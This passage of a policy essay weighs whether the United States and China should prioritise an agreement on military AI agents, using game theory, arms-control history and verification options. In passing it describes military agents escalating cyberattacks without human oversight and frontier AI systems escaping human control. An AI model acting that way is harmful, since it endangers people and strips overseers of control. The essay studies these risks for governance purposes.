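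Bessent's version of the Trump–Xi agreement would be much stricter if taken literally. If humans must be involved in every military decision made with AI, an agent would not be allowed to disable a server while the agent's operators are asleep. A ship-defence gun might not be allowed to fire in automatic mode either, if its software counts as AI. The two governments are unlikely to have meant to give up such defences in a conversation, so "involved" probably means something looser, such as setting the rules in advance. An officer who approves a strike option after 29 seconds would also count as involved under the loosest reading.

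### The agent advising on nuclear use

The Biden–Xi statements cover "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. If an agent writes three options for a president and leaves out a fourth, the president who picks one of the three still makes that decision, so both governments could use such an agent without contradicting the statements.

Some existing commitments use broader wording. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Seoul blueprint of 2024 repeats that phrase. "Informing" would cover an AI agent that drafts a president's options. The wording wouldn't necessarily ban such an agent, because states could argue that staff who check its work provide the human involvement, but they would need staff to do the checking.

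The phrase has had mixed support. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, contained a similar sentence, but the revised version in November left it out. China declined to endorse the Seoul text. The United States and China therefore still share only the narrow commitment about the final decision. The Assembly's 2025 resolution covers the relevant systems, but the United States and Russia opposed it, so it is not evidence that the main nuclear powers accept limits on them.

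### A civilian framework that does address agents

Civilian AI rules mostly do not cover armed forces. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. The government document that deals most directly with agents, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), is also civilian. It advises organisations to limit which tools and data an agent can access, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, especially those that are hard to reverse. It also advises them to watch for automation bias among the people who give approval.

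These are close to the controls that would matter for the launcher agent, and they don't depend on whether the agent is part of a weapon. But Singapore wrote the framework as voluntary guidance for organisations such as businesses, and it doesn't bind any armed force, including Singapore's own.

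## The case for making military agents a priority for agreement

Singapore's framework is the only one dedicated to governing agents, according to the July assessment *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). Nobody has written a military equivalent that rival states accept. A small group of researchers and campaigners thinks governments should start working on one.

At least seven works that name agents discuss how to govern them in military or security use. Three of those ask states to act together:

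- Rickli and Knappe call it "crucial to address risks now during development", before deployment at scale. They suggest the CCW expert group and REAIM as places to discuss military agents, but doubt that such forums could produce comprehensive rules quickly.
- In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva want interaction between agents "on the agenda of ongoing initiatives for the international governance of AI". Defence is one of several sectors they have in mind.
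- Project Ploughshares, writing about "agentic warfare", wants international forums to move towards verification, incident reporting and "cooperative risk reduction".

The other four are less direct. Davidovic addresses the international governance community but recommends safeguards rather than a treaty. Sahoo's framework and CSIS's taxonomy are mainly for the institutions that build, buy and use agents. *Agentic AI and International Security*, published in November 2026 by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examines the risks agents pose to peace and ways to govern them.

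At least five more works address military AI in general: Sisson's exchange with three colleagues; UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025); Afina and Persi Paoli's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*; Argüello's policy brief (2026); and Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which gives an American and a Chinese view. Support for action on this wider subject does not imply support for starting with agents.

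None of the three calls for joint action argues that military agents should come before every other danger from AI. The full argument has to be put together from several works, and it has five premises:

1. When a military agent fails, it can harm the rival as well as the state using it.
2. One state's restraint does not remove the danger.
3. Rules are easier to set before armed forces depend on agents.
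4. Existing texts miss upstream functions, such as data fusion and planning.
5. Rivals already share some principles on human control.

If all five are true, rivals share a problem that neither can solve alone, have limited time to deal with it, and have a starting point for an agreement.

### Shared harm and one-sided restraint

The SIPRI essay illustrates shared harm with a thought experiment. One state sets an agent to break into networks, and another sets an agent to defend them. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it in faster, and the defending agent learns that active defence works better than waiting. Both are doing what their owners asked, but without human oversight they could drive each other into cyberattacks with real-world consequences. This scenario is consistent with the other ways agents could cause escalation.

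However, many failures would hurt only the state using the agent. An agent that sends fuel to the wrong port helps the enemy. A state that has learned to fool its rival's agents with planted data would want them to stay easy to fool, so it would have little reason to share advice on testing. When an agent picks the wrong target, the victims may live in a third country that is not part of the talks. Shared harm is therefore a good reason to negotiate over agents that operate in networks, close to another state's forces or near nuclear warning systems, but not over military agents as a whole.

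One side's restraint does not stop the other side from using agents. A state that requires a person to approve each step of its cyber defence still faces the attacker's agent, and may drop the approvals if they put it at too great a disadvantage. Rickli and Knappe already see the United States and China putting speed ahead of safety.

But a spiral needs two participants, so one side can often stop it. If the defending agent must ask for permission before it strikes back, the exchange in the SIPRI example may end there, even without an international agreement. Rickli and Knappe also think that states which rush to deploy insecure agents could lose out, and that "fast followers" who learn from others' mistakes might do better. States therefore have selfish reasons to be careful, but a state can't be sure on its own that its rival is being careful too. An agreement could provide that assurance.

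Even joint restraint by two powers would not remove all of the danger. Unreliability deters armies more than terrorists, who can use a tool that often fails. Argüello expects most states to buy or license military AI rather than develop it. That could help, because if American and Chinese suppliers dominate the market, limits on their products would reach many other armies.

### Acting before armies depend on agents

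The usual precedent for early rules is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted as a CCW protocol in 1995. The ICRC (2026) notes that the ban came before use of these weapons became widespread, and warns that the risks of autonomous weapons will be "far harder to contain" after wide deployment. The United States, China and Russia all joined the laser protocol, but none of them has joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which many armies already had in large numbers.

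Timing may not explain the difference. Blinding lasers were of limited use, so states lost little by giving them up, whereas agents could help with almost everything a headquarters does. The ICRC also counts the landmine treaty as a success, so rules that come late can still achieve something.

A more modest version of the premise seems right, because engineers can add a log or an approval step to an agent fairly easily before a staff has reorganised its work around the agent. The SIPRI essay warns that adding safeguards after broad adoption is often "costly and cumbersome". That essay described agents that could manage calendars and book flights. About a year later the Pentagon launched Agent Network, so the period before broad adoption may already be ending for some uses.

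### Missing rules and common ground

None of the main international texts deals specifically with planning agents or cyber agents. Part of the reason is historical. SIPRI notes that governments long discussed military AI in terms of autonomous weapons and have paid more attention to the wider subject only since 2023. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the first UN gathering devoted to the wider subject took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026.

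The law of armed conflict already applies to agents, and existing forums can take them up, so a gap in the rules doesn't prove that a new agreement is needed. The REAIM summit in February held a panel on agents, according to SIPRI. Civilian cybersecurity agencies have taken this approach in joint guidance that treats the security of agents as part of broader cybersecurity governance rather than a separate discipline, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. This is a fair objection to creating a new forum, but a weaker one to making military agents a priority for agreement, because an existing forum will only deal with planning agents if some government puts them on the agenda.

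Despite their rivalry, the United States and China appear to share many concerns about AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. On a scale of weak, moderate and strong, it rated the overlap as at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. Both sides worry about unreliable systems and about users who can't see how a system works, and the launcher agent's unexplained crane is an example of both problems.

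However, the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump revoked one of the most important American ones, and they studied AI policy in general rather than military doctrine. The statements by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons are more relevant but much narrower. Specialists also partly agree on the problem that matters most for agents. Like Davidovic, Sun Chenghao argues, in his reply to Sisson, that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems is often reduced to "formal approval or symbolic oversight".

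Agreement that people should control the use of force may not go very far. Sahoo finds broad consensus on this principle but much less success in specifying how people would control agents. Rivals also differ in how strongly they support the principle. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

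### How Sisson and Xiao would set priorities

Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that an agreement on military agents is worthwhile. Whether it should be a priority also depends on what else governments could do with their limited negotiators and goodwill. Sisson's paper addresses this problem for military AI in general. She argues that the United States and China first need a method for deciding which causes of a crisis to address, and she proposes three such methods.

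- **Risk** multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness. An accident with a 50% chance of killing 200 people and one with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 would rank equally, at 100 expected deaths. But nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probabilities for military AI.
- **Volume** counts the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis. This gives relative weights, but they are incomplete because people can't foresee every scenario.
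- **Maturity** asks how soon a capability will be ready for military use. The answer depends on forecasts that need constant updating.

States could also combine these methods or give extra weight to harm to civilians. Sisson sees no basis for trusting one method more than another, but says this uncertainty does not excuse inaction.

Military agents rank high under two of the three methods for setting priorities, because they feature in many scenarios, given the range of jobs they can do, and because some are already in use. The risk method cannot rank them, since nobody can say how likely an agent is to start a war. Sun prefers a hybrid that puts mature applications first and monitors newer ones, because an immature technology may suddenly "leapfrog into use". This is roughly what happened with planning agents in 2026.

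Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, replying to Sisson in November 2025, thinks the main obstacle is mistrust. Xiao describes the competition over AI as a security dilemma, in which each state takes steps to protect itself, the other can't be sure of its intentions and responds in kind, and both end up less secure. Washington says its export controls on advanced technology protect national security, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. Xiao concludes that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward".

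Xiao proposes that the two governments identify the subjects that are too sensitive for cooperation, avoid adding to them, and start with less sensitive ones, such as safety principles and best practices. Xiao calls these boundaries "red lines", but Sun uses the phrase for military uses of AI that the major powers would ban. People who call for red lines may therefore want nearly opposite things.

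Under Xiao's ordering, agents that help choose targets would probably have to wait, since both armies would consider them sensitive. But Xiao also cites the Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons as proof that two rivals can agree on a matter of existential importance, and few subjects are more sensitive than nuclear weapons. Sensitivity alone therefore can't determine which subjects should be negotiated first.

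The two positions are closer than they first appear. Xiao welcomes a joint ranking of risks because working on it could reduce misunderstanding, and Sisson acknowledges in her closing comment that her model leaves out much of the politics. She hopes the model will help people in both countries prepare for a time when more is possible. But deployment will go ahead while the two countries wait for trust to develop, which favours starting with steps that need little of it.

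### Four competing subjects

The table compares military agents with four other candidates for agreement. The entries are rough judgments. "Frontier models" are the most capable AI models at any given time. Losing control of one means people can no longer correct it or shut it down.

| Subject | Severity | Likelihood | Urgency | Ease of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military agents | From one wrong strike to a war between states | Errors almost certain; war unlikely but unmeasured | High, since use has begun | Hard overall, easier for narrow uses |
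| AI in nuclear command | Nuclear war | Probably low | Medium | Easiest, since leaders have agreed on a minimum |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | Up to a pandemic | Uncertain | Medium and rising | Fairly easy where the threat is non-state groups |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Usually limited, but severe against power or command systems | Already happening | High | Hard, since both states use it |
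| Loss of control over frontier models | Possibly human extinction | Disputed | High if rapid progress continues | Shared fear, but strong competition |

Nuclear command has the strongest case for priority, and in a sense states have already put it first. SIPRI (2025) identifies a few state-led initiatives that directly address it, including a joint working paper by Britain, France and the United States. The United States and China still haven't settled how far AI may inform a nuclear decision.

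Keeping biological weapons from terrorists is a strong competing priority because an agreement to do so would require neither army to give up much. Rickli and Knappe describe a 2023 exercise in which chatbots gave students the names of four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. As of April 2026 they knew of no case in which anyone had turned a language model's answers into a weapon, but they expect agents to make this easier. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who also replied to Sisson, thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists.

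A military cyber agent belongs in both the cyberattack row and the military agents row. Rickli and Knappe want the initial focus to be on protecting digital spaces from the misuse of agents. Agreement on cyberattack would be hard because, as Kahl notes, the same kinds of software are likely to run on both military and civilian networks.

Loss of control has the highest possible stakes. Wasil and Durgin (2024) found in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* that experts in the US and China had publicly worried about AI systems escaping human control. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on limits for the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026, a deadline they will almost certainly miss. Anyone who thinks loss of control is likely within a few years should probably rank it above military agents as a priority for agreement.

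Military agents tie for first on urgency and do not rank first on any other criterion. This is enough to make them one of several early subjects for agreement, especially where they overlap with the others, but not the single priority. Kahl suggests, for example, that the two countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. This would restrain some of the most dangerous cyber agents without requiring either government to accept limits on agents in general.

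### Is the subject ready?

Some of the best evidence that agents are immature comes from people who want to regulate them, such as Rickli and Knappe. Rules written now might rest on guesses, and could ban something harmless while missing the real danger. Afina and Persi Paoli warn that red lines must be based on evidence, not exaggerated fears.

This is a good argument against detailed technical limits, but it is less convincing against rules on which actions need a person's approval, because those rules don't depend on how capable an agent is. Unreliable agents are safe to ignore only if nobody uses them, so an agent's immaturity is a reason to act once a headquarters relies on it for targeting.

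Defining an agent is a more awkward problem, because companies don't agree on what one is and negotiators could spend years on the word. Afina and Persi Paoli think universal definitions in this field are unattainable and note that constant disagreement can delay progress, as it did in the early years of the CCW expert group. They recommend a shared lexicon that records how each state uses its terms. Classifying systems by the authority delegated to them, as CSIS partly does, would also help, because two governments could then agree that a person must approve any active response to an intrusion without agreeing on what to call the software that proposes it.

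### Should autonomous weapons come first?

Many campaigners would rather finish the narrower task of regulating weapons that choose their own targets. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that these weapons are no longer hypothetical. About two years earlier, ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. According to a Ukrainian drone maker, AI had identified the targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to such a weapon.

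International rules also have powerful supporters. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reports that in August the two organizations renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, though not a complete ban. The next month, ministers and UN officials called for treaty talks at a New York forum backed by six governments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

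States can take up planning agents at REAIM or in direct talks between the United States and China, without waiting for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons to finish. The Geneva talks could run until 2028, and even a good result would probably leave out planning agents. There is a strong case for keeping agents out of those talks. Autonomous weapons have known victims, a draft text and a public that understands the danger, all of which planning agents lack, and adding agents could give opponents another reason to delay.

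### The argument for adoption

Supporters of adoption think that an early agreement could do harm. If states that test their systems and respect the law hold back, less careful states will learn to use agents first and set the example for everyone else. Better agents might also spare civilians, and a clear lead might deter an attack. Scale AI sells military agents, and its *Agentic Warfare* claims that the first nation to make full use of them in military decisions "will shape the course of the 21st century".

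The argument about deterrence has a problem, because a government that expects to lose quickly has a reason to strike early or to give its own agents more authority. Project Ploughshares quotes one of the argument's supporters, Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, who predicted victory "before technologically inferior forces even grasp that the game is under way".

The argument about responsible use is better, but it is compatible with an agreement. A state that already tests its agents and keeps people in charge of dangerous actions would give up little by promising to continue, and would gain something if its rival made the same promise and kept it. It would lose much more from a ban on useful agents, but Rickli and Knappe think even a ban limited to uses such as autonomous weapons is unlikely.

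## Whether rival states have reason to agree and comply

A government has little reason to trust a rival's promise to keep people in charge of an agent's most dangerous actions if the rival would gain by breaking it. Before signing, each government has to guess what the other would do afterwards, knowing that the other is making the same guess about it.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma that Xiao sees in the competition over AI can start an arms race even if neither government wants to attack. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, treats it as one of the main obstacles to cooperation. Suppose a navy lets its agents jam approaching drones without human approval, purely to protect its ships. Its neighbour sees a force that can now act within a second and gives its own agents the same authority, which puts both navies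 in more danger.

Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memo concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

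The dilemma is milder for a state that can survive being cheated, because it can wait to see what its rival does. It is worse when leaders assume everyone knows that their country's weapons are defensive, because they then take any objection as proof of hostility.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when restraint makes sense. Suppose two rival states decide at the same time whether to require a person to approve certain dangerous actions by their agents (restrain) or let the agents take those actions alone (deploy). The table gives made-up values for how well one state does in each case, and the same values apply to the other state.

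| The state's choice | First game, rival restrains | First game, rival deploys | Second game, rival restrains | Second game, rival deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Deploy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first game, a state that expects its rival to restrain gets 4 by deploying and 3 by restraining. If it expects its rival to deploy, it gets 1 by deploying and 0 by restraining. Deploying is better in either case, so both states deploy and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by deploying.

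In the second game, the risk of accidents cuts the value of deploying alone from 4 to 2. An agent acting without approval might sink a fishing boat or shut down a neutral country's hospital, and the state that deployed it would lose allies or face retaliation. A state now does better to hold back if its rival does, since 3 is more than 2, but it still does better to deploy if its rival deploys. This is a Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

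In the second game, a government's better choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to restrain. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and deployment is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above one half. A government that puts the chance at 60% expects 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from deployment. At 40% it expects 1.2 and 1.4, so it deploys.

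Accidents would probably also lower the value of mutual deployment. If that value fell from 1 to 0.5, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above one third. If it fell below 0, restraint would be better whatever the rival did.

More danger doesn't always favour restraint, however. Suppose agents work well alone and become dangerous only when two sides' agents react to each other, as in SIPRI's example of attacking and defending agents. Deploying alone would still be worth 4, but mutual deployment might be worth −1, which is less than the 0 a state gets by being the only one to hold back. Each state would then want to deploy only if the other held back. This game is called Chicken, and Jervis notes that each player tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. A government could do that by giving its agents wide authority early and announcing it.

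### Which game describes military agents?

Much of the disagreement about whether rivals can reach an agreement is about which payoffs they face. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the case for a Prisoner's Dilemma. It argues that in a geopolitical contest states value relative capability over absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and losing control of AI is a later one. Any state that pauses alone therefore loses security. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), see AI competition as closer to a Stag Hunt, in which part of the reward for cooperating is preventing mistakes such as reckless use of AI in a conflict. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, presents talks over autonomous strike drones as a Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt.

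*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states care much more about winning than about losing control, they race. As the harm they expect from losing control rises, their rivalry can become a game of trust like the Stag Hunt, in which each prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause too. If the expected harm rises far enough, both can come to prefer pausing whatever the other does.

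In this model, the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. An essay in Lawfare argues that a close race makes a truce more sensible, since both sides would get the technology at about the same time and the balance of power would stay the same. The two claims are compatible, because closely matched states may have the most to gain from an agreement and also the strongest temptation to break it.

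Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. But they write about frontier AI, and Roussel and colleagues write about superintelligence. Losing control of a superintelligence could ruin everyone, whereas a military agent's mistakes usually do much less harm to the state that uses it. This makes the first game more likely for military agents than these papers would suggest.

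The answer probably also depends on what the agent does. A planning agent offers a large advantage, and many of the people its errors kill will be foreigners, so the state using it may suffer little harm. That looks like the first game. The Pentagon's January strategy, which ranks slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, suggests that American officials see it that way. Letting an agent launch nuclear weapons offers a much smaller advantage and could destroy the country that allowed it, which looks like the second game or an even safer one.

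It is harder to say whether rival states would agree to limit cyber agents, because their incentives depend on what the agents do. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts jointly warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Both countries would face that danger, so each may do best to refrain from this use if the other does. An agent that quietly steals documents is less risky for the state using it, and few governments would give it up.

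Governments act on their own estimates of the payoffs. If one thinks that deploying alone is worth 4 and the other thinks it is worth 2, the first will deploy, and the second will too once it expects the first to deploy. Good evidence about how often agents fail could therefore make restraint more attractive, if it convinced both sides.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) raises a more basic objection, that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict. It recommends studying how states can enforce agreements without a government above them, which a game played only once can't capture.

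### Restraint over many rounds

States that face each other repeatedly can punish cheating, so restraint is possible even in the first game. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) describes how reciprocity can lead to cooperation if states care enough about their future dealings (the "shadow of the future") and each side can tell whether the other is cooperating.

Suppose the two states play the first game repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.8, so that each round counts for 80% as much as the one before. The discount could reflect governments caring more about the near future, or a 20% chance each round that the relationship ends. Suppose also that each state shows restraint until it discovers that the other has deployed, and then deploys in every round after that.

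Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.8² and so on, or 15 in total. A state that cheats gets 4 in every round until its rival finds out, and 1 in every round after that. If it cheats undetected for *k* rounds, its total is 20 − 15 × 0.8^*k*. Restraint is at least as good when that total is at most 15, which requires 0.8^*k* to be at least 1/3.

| Rounds of cheating before discovery | 0.8^*k* | Total value of cheating | Better choice |
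|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 8.0 | Restrain |
| 2 | 0.64 | 10.4 | Restrain |
| 3 | 0.51 | 12.3 | Restrain |
| 4 | 0.41 | 13.9 | Restrain |
| 5 | 0.33 (just under 1/3) | 15.1 | Cheat |

Restraint therefore holds as long as each side can catch cheating within four rounds. The limit would be ten rounds with a discount factor of 0.9 and two with a factor of 0.6. A government that expects a war soon cares less about later rounds, so its rival would have to catch it cheating sooner for restraint to hold.

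The calculation assumes that a state can still respond effectively once it discovers the cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier AI development during which that could stop being true. In the model, the leading country starts six months ahead, and its rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the rival would need only 5.7 months. In Gan's main example, an agreement is sustainable for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

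These figures come from a scenario about frontier models and don't apply to military agents. The problem could be worse for agents, because an army that already has a capable one can cheat without secret research. It can give the agent more authority overnight, perhaps just before an attack that leaves its rival no later chance to retaliate.

Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if the other hasn't. For example, two navies could begin with an agreement on patrol drones in a single strait before discussing anything that would decide a war.

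### The sceptics' case

In July 2026, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argued that the United States should reject arms control for AI because China would use an agreement to gain an advantage. They were writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). They say China favours arms control for AI for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will make Americans obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party ensures that nobody in China has to. The second is that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so rules that slow everyone else would help it catch up.

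They add that checking compliance is almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. Even violations that are discovered may go unpunished. The other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating the treaty's arms limits but lacked the will to enforce them. This is a serious problem for the repeated game, which works only if states both find and punish cheating.

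Dodge and Hochberg instead propose denying China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the inputs to advanced AI, including chips, cloud access and trained engineers, and moving as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

Their argument is stronger against some agreements than others. A rule that a person must approve any nuclear launch wouldn't slow American laboratories or help Chinese ones, so their second reason doesn't apply. Their first reason also applies less, because a state has little motive to cheat if deploying alone is worth less to it than mutual restraint. The argument is hard to answer for planning agents, because deploying them gives a large advantage and other states can't see the software. If America reliably kept its word, it would get 0 in the first game while China got 4.

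The proposed alternative has gaps too. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that, despite current export controls, restricted chips reach China through fraud and Chinese buyers seek access to others through cloud services. Denying China new chips also wouldn't remove the models it already has, and running a trained model takes much less computing power than training one. Export controls might keep Chinese agents behind American ones, but they wouldn't prevent encounters between them at sea.

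### Replies from CNAS

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, had answered several of these points two months earlier. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler concede that China's record on earlier commitments, such as a 2015 cybersecurity deal, is a reason for vigilance. But they argue that the United States and China share an interest in strategic stability and avoiding unintended escalation, and that few other subjects in AI align their interests so well. They add that the United States could also use talks to give firm warnings about how it would respond to particular behaviour.

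They ask what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous ship collides with another's. Neither government gains if one mistakes such an accident for an attack, so neither has much reason to break a promise to explain it. The main exception is a government that attacks deliberately and claims it was an accident.

CNAS and the sceptics are therefore partly arguing about different things. Stokes and Remler make a good case for talks and for measures that clear up accidents, and they want to avoid "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation. They don't show that China would keep to a limit that put it at a disadvantage, or that the United States would notice if China broke it.

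In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, November 2025), Stokes and two colleagues also offer a different explanation of why China wants to talk. They point out that China had little part in designing the Cold War's nuclear agreements but is a major power at the start of the AI age. A government in that position might want to help write the rules whether or not it meant to break them. China could have both motives, and its public statements aren't enough to distinguish them.

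### How Chinese writers see it

In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University agrees with the sceptics that the competition is real, and writes that neither China nor the United States is likely to make concessions on its own initiative. He thinks the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He considers their competition worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both hope to use AI to change the military balance in their favour, rather than merely preserve the status quo. That makes the first game more plausible, since a state that wants to change the balance gains more from deploying alone.

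China's interest in restraint is clearest at the nuclear level. Qi shares the worry that AI could expose the weaker side's nuclear forces to a first strike. This is a particular concern for China because it has far fewer warheads than the United States. Qi sees the most direct competition in battlefield uses, such as faster intelligence and strikes, and the strongest basis for cooperation in addressing risks to nuclear stability.

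Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a similar warning from the Chinese government, which said in 2021 that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. She adds that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule. That could make Beijing more cautious about systems it can't control, but also more reluctant to let foreigners inspect them.

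Chinese suspicions partly mirror American ones. Dodge and Hochberg see China's enthusiasm for rules as a trick, and Beijing can see America's lack of enthusiasm as a plan to stay ahead. A commentary in China-US Focus says American policy has moved from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas", possibly at the expense of China and others. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, a senior White House official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI while China endorsed multilateral oversight, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

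States can be suspicious of a pledge even when it is easy to make. According to The Diplomat (2024), a pledge on human control of nuclear weapons did not appeal to China as a bargaining point because the United States had already made that commitment unilaterally. China could therefore seem to be coaxed into accepting an American position and getting nothing in return. China agreed to the pledge a few months later, which suggests that such suspicions can delay an agreement without ruling it out.

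### When arms control has worked

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) examines past attempts to restrict weapons and sorts the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. An agreement is desirable if a weapon seems horrible or destabilising enough to outweigh its military value. It is feasible if the rule is clear, states are able to obey it and can check on each other, and only a few countries are needed for it to work. An agreement's legal status seems to matter little. States mostly comply because they fear that others will respond in kind. A study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

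The ban on blinding lasers met most of these conditions. The weapons were of little use and seemed cruel. The rule was also clear, because it prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness instead of setting a limit on their power. Negotiators therefore did not have to predict how lasers would develop. The ban has held so far.

Early in the Second World War, an accident ended British and German restraint in bombing cities. Both countries wanted to avoid such bombing, and fear of retaliation at first kept them to military targets. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz.

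An agent could also break a rule by accident, by misreading an order or a map. Permanent retaliation, which deters deliberate cheating in the repeated game, would then end an agreement that both sides wanted to keep. Allowing time for an explanation and matching the response to the offence would be safer, although milder punishment would also do less to deter deliberate cheating.

Judged by these conditions, a general limit on military agents looks unpromising. Agents are useful for many tasks, a planning program doesn't horrify people the way a blinding weapon does, and a rival can't see what the software is permitted to do. A rule against letting an agent launch nuclear weapons looks much more promising, because it is clear and states would give up little by following it. Lamberth and Scharre warn that outsiders couldn't observe whether a state was obeying a limit on AI in nuclear command,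 but that matters less when breaking the rule would mostly endanger the state that broke it.

### Russia and smaller powers

A third country can prevent two rivals from reaching an agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American fears that the US arsenal might be too small as China expands its own. It expresses doubt that the treaty-based approach can work among three nuclear "peers", but identifies more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons. Russia may be hard to bring into an agreement while it is at war, since promises about the future matter less when drones that need no human approval could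 help it now.

Smaller rivals also have reasons to deploy agents quickly. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that states in such conflicts might deploy agents hastily if moving first brings an advantage, but be more careful if an error could be disastrous. Their choice would again depend on how much they expect to gain by deploying alone.

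The United States and China don't need all these countries for every agreement. A rule about how American and Chinese patrol drones behave near each other would leave both countries free to act differently towards Russia. A limit on planning agents would be much harder to confine to two countries, because an army that gave them up for one opponent would not have them against others.

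## What an agreement could require and how it could be checked

Restraint between rivals lasts only if each can catch the other's cheating soon enough. A rival can follow a patrol drone on radar, but it can't see which trucks a planning agent has ruled out. Of the many commitments governments could make, those that would most change how a headquarters works are generally the hardest for outsiders to check.

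The table lists eight, roughly from least to most demanding. The entries are rough judgments about the launcher agent and the army that uses it.

| Commitment | Change in the launcher example | Cost | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | None at first, but both sides would know whether the agent counts | Experts' time | The published text |
| Exchange of testing practice | Staff might test the agent on more decoys and cranes | May reveal weaknesses or improve the rival's agents | Whatever the other side presents |
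| Incident hotline | One call could explain a strike on a crane across the border | Admitting errors | Whether anyone answers |
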